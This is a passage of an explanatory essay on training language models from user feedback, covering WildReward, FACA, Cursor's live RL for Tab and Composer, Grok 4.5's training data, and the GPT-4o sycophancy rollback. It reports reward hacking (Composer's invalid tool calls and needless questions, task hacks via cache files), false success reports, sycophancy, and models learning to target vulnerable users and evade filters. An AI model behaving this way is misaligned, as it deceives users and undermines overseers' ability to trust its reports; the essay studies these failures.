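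To test WildReward in training, Peng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a preference pair. The average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model, ArmoRM, chose the pairs. When Llama wrote all its answers before training began, the average reached only 58.6. WildReward's scores seem to be of much use only when the answers are on-policy, meaning that the current version of the model writes them as it trains.

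When a user's message was unclear, the labelling instructions let gpt-oss-120b judge the answer itself and mark a good one as positive engagement or a bad one as rejected. Some of WildReward's ability may therefore come from gpt-oss-120b's judgments rather than users' feedback, and the published comparisons don't separate the two.

### The refusal check

Users often complain when a model refuses a dangerous request, and a reward model trained on those complaints would learn that refusing is bad. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b review the negative labels for refusals and decide whether each refused request was harmful. This corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. They then retrained the 4-billion-parameter version without the check, without the search for hidden positive feedback, and without either:

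| Training data | Harmful requests: prefers the refusal | Normal requests: prefers the helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| No refusal check | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| No search for hidden positive feedback | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Neither | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the check, the reward model scored the refusal higher for only 28.5% of harmful requests. With it, the figure was 90.4%, but the model also wrongly scored a refusal higher for 28% of normal requests, up from 3%. Average accuracy across the two kinds of request still rose from about 63% to 81%. This is a surprisingly large effect for only 572 labels. Refusals may be so rare in the data that these examples determine most of what the model learns about them.

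The check only covers refusals. If a user rejects a correct date or sound code, the label still counts against the answer, though other users' reactions to similar answers may outweigh it. Silence produces no label, and neither do most neutral replies. Most satisfied users probably just move on, so the training data greatly overrepresents criticism relative to praise.

### Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment: a score for a stretch of work

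For agents, one score per conversation is too coarse, but a score for every token may be hard to justify when the user never sees most of the work. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), which scores each "user-to-user segment", meaning everything the agent writes and does between one user message and the next.

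The agent practises customer service with a simulated user, played by the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With each message, the simulator also outputs a private label for what the user is doing. The agent never sees this label, but training converts it into a score for the preceding segment:

| What the simulated user does | Score |
|---|---|
| Confirms a proposal, reveals a requested fact or ends a completed task | +1 |
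| Stays vague, or the simulator's output is invalid | 0 |
| Asks for clarification, challenges a solution or changes their mind | −1 |

The agent attempts each task eight times. Training compares a segment's score with those of the segments at the same position in the other attempts, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. This gives the reaction advantage $A^p$. A program also checks whether the agent completed the task, for example whether it changed the right booking, and the same calculation on those results gives the outcome advantage $A^o$. Each token in the segment then receives

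$$A=A^o+0.5\,A^p$$

Suppose four of the eight attempts succeed, so $A^o$ is +1 for these and −1 for the failures. In the second segment, six simulated users react well and two object, so $A^p$ is about +0.58 for the good reactions and −1.73 for the objections. A segment that drew an objection in a successful attempt gets 1 − 0.87 = +0.13, while one that drew a good reaction in a failed attempt gets −1 + 0.29 = −0.71. The reaction adjusts the credit, but in this case its sign still depends on the outcome.

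If all eight attempts in a group succeed or all fail, the outcome advantage is zero and only the users' reactions can distinguish between segments. This happened in 39% of groups for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 31% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

### Most of the gain came from phone repairs

Zhao and colleagues compared FACA with training on outcomes alone, running each method three times with the same simulator and starting model. FACA raised the average success rate over nine sets of customer-service tasks from 34.7% to 40.6% for the smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the larger one.

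Most of this gain came from the two Telecom sets, which weren't part of the reinforcement learning. On one of them, the larger model's success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6%. The average gain over the other seven sets was 2.7 points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger.

Telecom tasks suit the method because the user carries out some of the steps. In one task, the agent asks a customer with slow mobile data to check a setting, and the customer reports that the phone is on "2G only". The customer's next message shows directly whether the agent's instructions worked. In an airline task, the agent may change a booking in a database that the customer can't see, so the customer's reaction is weaker evidence of whether the change was right.

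The researchers also altered the reaction scores to see whether their content mattered. These are single runs of the smaller model:

| Reaction scores | Average of nine sets | Average of the two Telecom sets |
|---|---|---|
| None, outcomes only | 34.7 | 30.3 |
| Correct segment | 39.4 | 47.4 |
| Moved by one segment | 33.9 | 29.4 |
| Randomised | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| Reversed | 15.1 | 17.1 |

Moving or randomising the scores removed the benefit, so the method depends on crediting the right segment with the right reaction.

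FACA has some protection against mistaken users because a program checks the final result. If a user objects to a correct refusal, the segment loses some credit, but the attempt still earns its outcome reward. The labels can be misleading in other ways. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could earn credit by asking unnecessary questions, since any requested fact counts as progress. The agent also loses a point when the user changes their mind, even if it did nothing wrong. The simulator doesn't receive the raw results of the agent's tool calls, so it may confirm work that the agent only says it has done. If the user doesn't react, no reaction score is added, but the outcome score remains.

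Real users don't label their messages, and most chatbot requests have no program to check the answer. A company would need a classifier to infer users' reactions from their messages, and GPT-4o-mini missed most of the feedback when Liu and colleagues tried this on ordinary chats. Zhao and colleagues leave both the classifier and real users to future work.

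## Cursor: reinforcement learning on live coding sessions

Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment relied on simulated users who labelled their own reactions. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains models on the reactions of its real customers. It began with Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it in the code. The programmer either accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key or ignores it and keeps typing. These reactions are much easier to interpret than a written follow-up because there are only two, and each applies to a single suggestion.

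### Tab: when a suggestion is worth showing

Tab runs every time a user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, point out that often nobody could know what the programmer will do next, and then it is best to show nothing. GitHub Copilot handled this with a separate filter. It calculated a score from 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back, using rewards like these:

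| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| Tab shows a suggestion and the user accepts it | +0.75 |
| Tab shows a suggestion and the user rejects it | −0.25 |
| Tab shows nothing | 0 |

If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

Showing it therefore has a positive expected reward only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Rewards of 1 − t and −t would set the threshold at any other value t. Cursor chose 25%, which means that one useful suggestion makes up for three distracting ones. The reward Cursor actually uses also accounts for the suggestion's size, since otherwise a closing bracket would earn as much as a whole function, and for the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

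Training uses a policy gradient, the same kind of update as in self-distillation, but with the reward in place of a separate advantage for each token:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{s,\ a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is what Tab does (including showing nothing), and R is the reward. Suppose that in 100 similar situations Tab makes 50 suggestions and users accept 5 of them. The acceptances add 3.75 to the total reward and the 45 rejections subtract 11.25, so the update makes suggestions less likely in such situations. Showing nothing has a reward of zero, so the update doesn't directly reinforce it, but it becomes more likely as suggestions become less likely.

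As with self-distillation, the formula holds only for actions by the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to send the new version to users and collect their reactions again. This took 1.5 to 2 hours per step when Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described it in 2025.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The benefit was fewer distractions, and a good filter might have achieved some of the same effect.

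Training on users' reactions to suggestions requires a rule for what counts as a rejection, even when the reaction is only yes or no. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open version of Tab's training, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who reads a long suggestion for eleven seconds and then accepts it would be counted as rejecting it. The RLinf team had too few real users to test this, so they used a language model to rate the suggestions. The rating of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, overtaking that of a model with 32 billion. This is encouraging for the training method but is weak evidence of what programmers would accept.

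### The five-hour loop for Composer

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. It reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, so a user's reaction applies to much more work than a reaction to Tab does. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor had extended live training to it:

1. Cursor serves a *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model, to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for them.
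2. Software in the editor records how users respond to Composer's work.
3. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
4. Training adjusts all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
5. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
6. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one and the loop starts again.

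The loop takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This speed keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues warn that old data makes it easier to push a change too far. Suppose users complain that Composer writes too many comments in their code, and one update fixes this. Further updates on the same complaints would keep removing comments, whereas new sessions would show that users were now satisfied or wanted some comments back.

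The batches have to be large because the rewards are noisy. In a simulated task, the model can try the same problem 16 or 128 times, and comparing the attempts shows which were better than usual. With a real user, it gets only one attempt. If the user complains, the answer may have been bad, the task unusually hard, or the request unclear. These differences average out only over many sessions, and halving the noise takes four times as many sessions.

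### What changed for users

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and compares what they do:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Time taken to respond | −10.3% |

This evidence is rare because customers judged the model while doing their own work, whereas most of the earlier experiments relied on language models or hired annotators. But the gains in satisfaction were small. If the changes are relative and 10% of sessions originally drew a dissatisfied follow-up, about 9.7% would do so with the new version. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 140,000 sessions with each version. Cursor probably has that many, but it did not publish the number of sessions or the margins of error.

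The measures are also close to what the training rewards. Users could be keeping a larger share of edits because the edits are better, or because Composer avoided risky ones, which would raise the score without helping users more. Faster answers might explain part of the fall in complaints. The test compared versions of Composer in live use, so it can't show whether the same amount of extra training on simulated tasks would have done as well.

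### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer found two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work.

Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a command in the wrong format. A failed task could bring a negative reward, but an invalid call brought none, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Discarded examples have no direct effect on training, but the policy gradient may explain how this happened. Each failure after a valid call makes valid calls less likely on similar tasks, which raises the total probability of other outputs. Invalid calls could gain some of that probability because they were never penalized. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

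The other hack was to ask clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Tab can likewise avoid a penalty by showing no suggestion. This is intentional, because showing nothing does the user no harm, and Tab still loses reward if it withholds a suggestion that people would have accepted. But Composer's reward had a quirk that kept favouring questions no matter how rare edits became. Jackson and colleagues don't explain the quirk, but they report that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if they had left it alone.

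Some questions are useful, so Cursor couldn't just penalise them all. It changed the reward to stabilise the rate of edits but didn't publish the new formula. An invented example shows how a small penalty could work. If a kept edit earns +1 and a rejected one −1, an edit with probability p of being kept earns 2p − 1 on average. If a question earns 0, asking is better than editing when p is below 50%. A penalty of 0.4 per question lowers that threshold to 30%, below which a programmer would probably prefer a question too.

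### Do real users make hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to cheat, because the model can exploit flaws in how Cursor collects data, interprets it or calculates rewards. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with, because users object when they don't get what they need, whereas a model that cheats on a simulated task just gets a higher score. Each hack therefore helps reveal a bug in the training system.

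Cursor's examples give this argument only limited support. Users may well have objected to the broken tool calls, but Cursor discarded those examples, so the objections couldn't affect the reward. Cursor noticed the excess questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, not because the reward fell. In both cases, the cheating worked until engineers changed the rules.

Engineers also catch cheating in simulated tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, about a model released in May 2026, describes a task in which the agent had to rebuild a deleted feature. The agent found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the description of a deleted function. In another task, it decompiled a Java program to reconstruct an outside company's software interface. Cursor used monitoring agents to find both hacks. These cases don't show which kind of training produces more undetected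 hacks, because they include only the hacks that were found.

The argument works best for failures that a programmer notices at once, such as code that doesn't run. It works less well for code that runs today but will be hard to maintain, or for a false report of success that nobody checks. It fails when users like the behaviour that earns the reward, as they may with flattery. Jackson and colleagues do allow for this by saying that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, a condition that isn't met where hacks occur.

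Live training removes one opportunity for cheating. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes detect that they are in a fake environment, and then try tricks to get a better reward. A real customer's project has no signs of being fake, but a hack in live training affects paying customers until someone notices it.

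### Simulated environments still do most of the work

Cursor trains on live sessions because the person using a computer is much harder to simulate than the computer itself. Cursor can copy a code repository, install the same tools and run the same commands. But the person may write a vague request, interrupt halfway through or change their mind after seeing the result, and a model that plays this role will get some of it wrong. Jackson and colleagues call work on simulated users promising but say it unavoidably introduces errors.

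It doesn't follow that live training can replace simulation, and Cassano told Sequoia Capital that it can't. People won't use a bad model, so they won't give it any feedback to learn from. The two methods also differ in cost:

| | Simulated tasks | Live sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each task | Many | One |
| Source of the reward | Automatic scoring | Users' reactions |
| Cost of a bad attempt | Computing time | A customer's time |
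| Model needed at the start | Can still be learning the basics | Already good enough for people to use |
| Training chips | Busy nearly all the time | Idle for long periods between updates |

The chips sit idle because Cursor waits for users to react to the latest version of the model before updating it again, whereas simulated training can continue using slightly older attempts. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied part of the training infrastructure, called live training "the cherry on top".

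The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the rest of Composer 2's training. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, and trained it further on a large dataset that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on tasks chosen to reflect the most common uses of Cursor. Composer attempted each task several times in separate virtual machines, using the same tools as in the product, supported by a duplicate of Cursor's servers. The reward depended on whether the code was correct, concise and well engineered.

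Cursor also found ways to train for a pleasant experience without any users present. It added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. When Composer began to put long stretches of its reasoning into code comments, Cursor could add another reward to correct this. A further penalty discouraged wasted effort:

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

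The quantity x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, while k and q control the shape of the curve. With the invented values k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty is 2 at x = 3, 4 at x = 8 and 6 at x = 15. Each extra unit of work therefore adds less to the penalty than the one before. An unnecessary step on a simple request adds a large penalty, but the curve still allows hundreds of steps on a hard task.

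Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5 and 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. The report attributes the gain over Kimi to reinforcement learning and extra training on code. This gain shows how much Cursor could achieve with constructed tasks and favours the built-environment hypothesis, though it isn't directly comparable with the A/B results.

Cursor still used real sessions to build its test, drawing the CursorBench tasks from its own engineers' work with coding agents. The task descriptions have a median length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks in the comparison, and the solutions change a median of 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10. In one task, the engineer reports an error after several retries, points to some code and logs, and asks for a fix. The logs contain misleading warnings, and the cause is a bug in another tool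 that converts the code. A company without records of real work might not think to write such a task, or might give away too much in the description. Using session logs to choose what to test costs less than training on every reaction, and may provide much of their value.

Composer 2.5 relied more on constructed data, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Cursor also used a form of self-distillation to locate mistakes within long sessions. If the agent called a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a short reminder of the available tools at that point and trained the model towards the probabilities it gave with the reminder in context. This resembles the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, but uses a purpose-written hint instead of a user's complaint.

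### Grok 4.5 and trillions of tokens of Cursor data

The largest known use of Cursor's records is in Grok, the family of models from SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit. Cursor and SpaceXAI began a partnership on model training in April 2026 and released Grok 4.5 together on July 8, a date Axios' *Scoop* (2026) confirms. Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) that SpaceX's financial filings valued Cursor's shares in the deal at $60 billion.

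Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* states that training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering both existing software and interactions between developers and agents. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is more cautious. A footnote says the model received "supplemental training using anonymized Cursor workflow data" to improve its coding and its work as an agent. (Anonymising a session hides who wrote the code, though the code itself may still be confidential.)

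All the user messages in WildChat come to roughly 0.8 billion tokens, so trillions of tokens is more than a thousand times as much. But most of a coding session is files, commands and their output. SWE-chat has nearly nine tool calls for every user prompt, and the Cursor data also includes ordinary software. The corrections and changes of plan that make real sessions distinctive could be a very small part of the total, and neither company has published what share they make up.

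The companies also don't say how the model learned from the sessions. The description suggests that Grok 4.5 mostly learned to predict the recorded text, whereas Composer's live loop turns users' reactions into rewards. Cursor customers can choose models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, so many of the recorded answers probably came from those models. That would make the data heavily off-policy, and imitating it unfiltered would teach Grok the agents' mistakes too. Cursor describes the reinforcement learning stage separately, as training on hard problems in environments that groups of agents built and tested.

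### The leak into CursorBench

Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase. CursorBench draws on the work of Cursor's engineers, some of it in that codebase, so the model had trained on code it would later have to edit, and perhaps on finished versions of some of the changes. Cursor acknowledged that this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size and left CursorBench out of the launch results. Months earlier, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* had recommended the benchmark partly because private tasks avoid this kind of contamination.

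The accident removed the most informative test of real use. Cursor said it had deleted the code from the data for future models, but the effect may have persisted. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) reports CursorBench 3.2 scores of 66.7% for Grok 4.5 and 69.9% for Grok 4.6 at the same effort setting, but doesn't mention the leak beside them. Grok 4.6 builds on Grok 4.5 and learned partly from examples Grok 4.5 generated, so it may have inherited some familiarity with Cursor's code.

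Results on a later version of the benchmark are consistent with this. At its highest effort setting, Grok 4.6 beat every other model tested on CursorBench 3.2, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On CursorBench 4.0 it scored 40.4%, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's 41.7%. But the newer test has longer tasks, and Grok 4.6 ran at a lower effort setting, so the change in ranking doesn't prove that the leak inflated the older score.

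### What the traces contributed

No published test isolates the value of the Cursor data. Such a test would require training a second Grok 4.5 in the same way, but with the sessions replaced by an equal amount of ordinary code or synthetic sessions. Comparisons with older Grok models don't help much. Grok 4.5 scored 1535 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional office work, against 1085 for Grok 4.3, but the new model's training also drew on scientific problems, research papers and other professional work.

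On SpaceXAI's own test of whether an agent truthfully reports what it has done, Grok 4.5 scored 84%, compared with 59% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The real-trace hypothesis predicts this kind of result, because false reports are a common cause of complaints in real coding sessions and a model could learn from those complaints to avoid them. It could also learn this in a simulated environment that compares the agent's report with the actual files, as the test does. Without a version of Grok 4.5 trained on other data for comparison, the score fits both explanations.

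### Later models

Training for Grok 4.6 again used anonymised Cursor data, but the other additions were mostly synthetic. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes a longer period of supplemental training with selected model-generated material, and worked examples written by Grok 4.5 and filtered by automatic checks. Grok 4.6 may therefore have learned some things from real sessions indirectly, through the behaviour of Grok 4.5.

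Grok 4.7 was released on September 21. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) emphasises a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning on harder tasks, many of which take hours, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* gives the same account. The model scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, up from Grok 4.6's 40.4% but below the 51.8% of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. In November, Elon Musk said that Grok 4.8 had entered reinforcement learning after extensive revisions to its training. These included new fine-tuning data, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). None of these announcements quantifies what users' sessions contributed. Cursor took the name Grok Build on November 30, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

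The move to longer tasks makes a five-hour loop harder to run. In early 2026, users usually reacted within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. An agent that works alone for most of a day gets far fewer reactions, and some arrive after the model that did the work has been replaced. Jackson and colleagues expect each reaction to be more informative, because the user will be judging a finished result. But each reaction will also cover many more decisions, which makes credit assignment harder.

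## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: rewarding user approval

Programmers usually find out soon whether Composer's code works. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit their job may wait a year to learn whether the advice was good, but they know at once whether they liked it. In April 2025 OpenAI began using a reward based on that immediate reaction when training ChatGPT. Within days it withdrew the new model, which flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call such behavior *sycophancy* when it comes at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

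### The release and the rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The company began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong with the model, which was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

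OpenAI explained the failure twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that Tuesday, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gave more detail and a less certain diagnosis.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI uses a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory (what ChatGPT retains about a person between conversations) and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately.

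Before release, the automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style, and none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

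The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, and the new reward had trained the model to do well on those ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter users would have passed.

OpenAI established that it had added the reward based on users' ratings, that the model became noticeably more sycophantic, and that its tests missed this. The cause is less certain. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not publish the weight of the new reward, explain what the primary signal was, or report retraining the model with one change removed at a time. The ratings therefore probably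 contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

### How a small preference for flattery grows

A thumbs-up records a user's immediate approval of an answer, which usually but not always means the answer helped them. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan that will lose money. An honest answer that points out the flaw would get a thumbs-up from 60% of users, while a flattering answer that praises the plan would get one from 80%. The honest answer is worth +1 to the user and the flattering one −1. Before training, the model flatters 10% of the time.

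InstructGPT's training objective included a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from the starting model. The policy that maximises such an objective is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where r is the reward, here the chance of a thumbs-up, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Lowering β lets training push harder:

| Training | Flattering answers | Average approval | Average benefit |
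|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.62 | +0.80 |
| β = 0.2 | 23% | 0.65 | +0.54 |
| β = 0.1 | 45% | 0.69 | +0.10 |
| β = 0.05 | 86% | 0.77 | −0.72 |

Approval rises at every step while benefit falls. The users' preferences never changed, and most of them liked the honest answer too.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. If a share p of the starting model's answers agree with a user's false belief, training changes that share by

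$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is its average over the others. With β at 0.1, the formula gives the 35-point rise shown in the table for the business plan example. A model that almost never agrees with false beliefs has a p close to zero, so there is little for training to amplify. Agreeing answers can become more common under hard training even if their average reward is lower than that of honest answers, provided a few of them score extremely well.

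The same arithmetic makes OpenAI's suspicion about combined changes plausible. Suppose the main reward scores honest answers 0.10 higher than flattering ones, while the thumbs reward scores them 0.20 lower. If the thumbs reward gets 20% of the weight, honest answers still score 0.04 higher overall. If some other change narrows the main reward's gap to 0.04 and the thumbs reward isn't used, honest answers also score 0.04 higher. With both changes, flattering answers score 0.008 higher, so training starts to favour them, a problem that testing each change alone would miss.

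### Two earlier warnings

Researchers had already seen that it matters which user reaction a chatbot's replies are chosen to produce. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million messages that Meta's BlenderBot chatbot had sent to members of the public. They trained classifiers to predict how a user would react to a message. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies for each turn, and a classifier picked the one with the best predicted reaction. They did not retrain BlenderBot, so the results show only the effect of selecting among its replies.

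| Reaction the classifier favoured | Controversial | Unfriendly | Insincere | Net preference over the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BlenderBot) | 17.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% | |
| Any reply | 24.5% | 12.5% | 21.0% | −1.0 points |
| A reply of 20 words or more | 17.0% | 12.5% | 20.0% | +12.0 points |
| A joyful reply of five words or more | 8.5% | 6.0% | 22.5% | +9.5 points |

Selecting for any user reply produced the most controversial messages, perhaps because people answer when provoked. Selecting for long replies made the bot more unfriendly, yet this version had the largest lead when paid raters compared single messages. Selecting for joyful replies halved the controversial messages but did not make the bot more sincere. It would have been poor protection against GPT-4o's flattery, because being flattered makes people happy.

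*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The users were simulated, mostly by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also the model being trained. In each round, the model talked with these users, and training then made highly rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The updated model started the next round, and this continued until its ratings stopped improving.

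The researchers built 28 environments with about 128,000 opening prompts, in four areas where they expected trouble:

- **Therapy-style chats:** users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Bookings:** the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
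- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics:** users liked agreement, and the model learned to endorse even extreme views.

Llama was already safety-trained and at first behaved well almost everywhere, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The same happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

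In a further experiment on the therapy-style chats, most simulated users approved of good advice, and as few as 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The background text described this minority as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the rest appropriate advice. It still did so when the researchers stopped describing those users as gullible but left other differences it could use to identify them.

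Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Average scores barely reflect this kind of targeting, because a model that misleads every vulnerable user and nobody else still behaves properly in 98% of conversations.

The simulated users rewarded what their instructions told them to, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward the same things. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic, because users who made the harmful choice then had a good experience. The 2% result is more worrying because it requires only a small share of users to reward such behavior. Real chatbots may also have the cues needed to identify those users, either in long conversations or in a memory of earlier ones.

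### Sycophancy without user ratings

Approval may be only part of the cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, the models were on average about as sycophantic as the finished versions. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest rise after fine-tuning came after preference training, when OLMo 3's rate of echoing users' opinions went from 81.8% to 93.5% in a stage that used verifiable rewards rather than anyone's approval.

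*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. Models that had only learned to continue text rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, while every model with further training did so to some extent. Yang and colleagues, however, found that models gave in at rates of 59% to 78% even before fine-tuning. The studies may disagree because models that haven't been fine-tuned are hard to test in conversation, but in both studies, models gave in without any preference training.

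Neither study tested a reward based on live customer ratings, so they don't rule out the one OpenAI added as a cause of the sycophancy. They are consistent with OpenAI's account that its main reward had been restraining sycophancy. The ratings could have made GPT-4o more flattering by weakening that restraint, even without teaching it to flatter.

### Filters and counterweights

One remedy is to remove bad examples before training. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M show that users sometimes praise unsafe answers, and a second model can often spot these cases. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to discard conversations in which the model behaved harmfully. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about failed bookings to trying to talk people out of travelling, for example by bringing up the weather at their destination, a subtler tactic that the filter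 missed. Adding general safety examples was less effective. Even when they made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in therapy-style chats barely fell, although scores on standard safety tests improved.

Another remedy is to keep the approval reward and balance it with others. Meta tried this on real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether someone would put a heart on an answer from Meta's assistant, which happened about once in 1,000 messages. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), and compared three versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts each:

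| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes in reply to every message. Both trained versions also produced about half as many follow-up questions.

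This reward hack was easy to notice, but it probably explains little of the gain in hearts. Per 100,000 messages, the most heavily trained version received about 28 more hearts and wrote "bye" about 2,080 more times. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. If that ratio still held, the extra goodbyes would have accounted for about two of the 28 hearts. Much of the rest may have come from the model's more cheerful tone, which is harder to recognise as a problem.

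The counterweights limited the damage, but helpfulness and safety scores both still fell. Han and colleagues also tried removing examples that penalised proper refusals, which helped only marginally, whereas WildReward's refusal check had a large effect. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer is already helpful, so that charm can't make up for a poor answer, but they did not test this.

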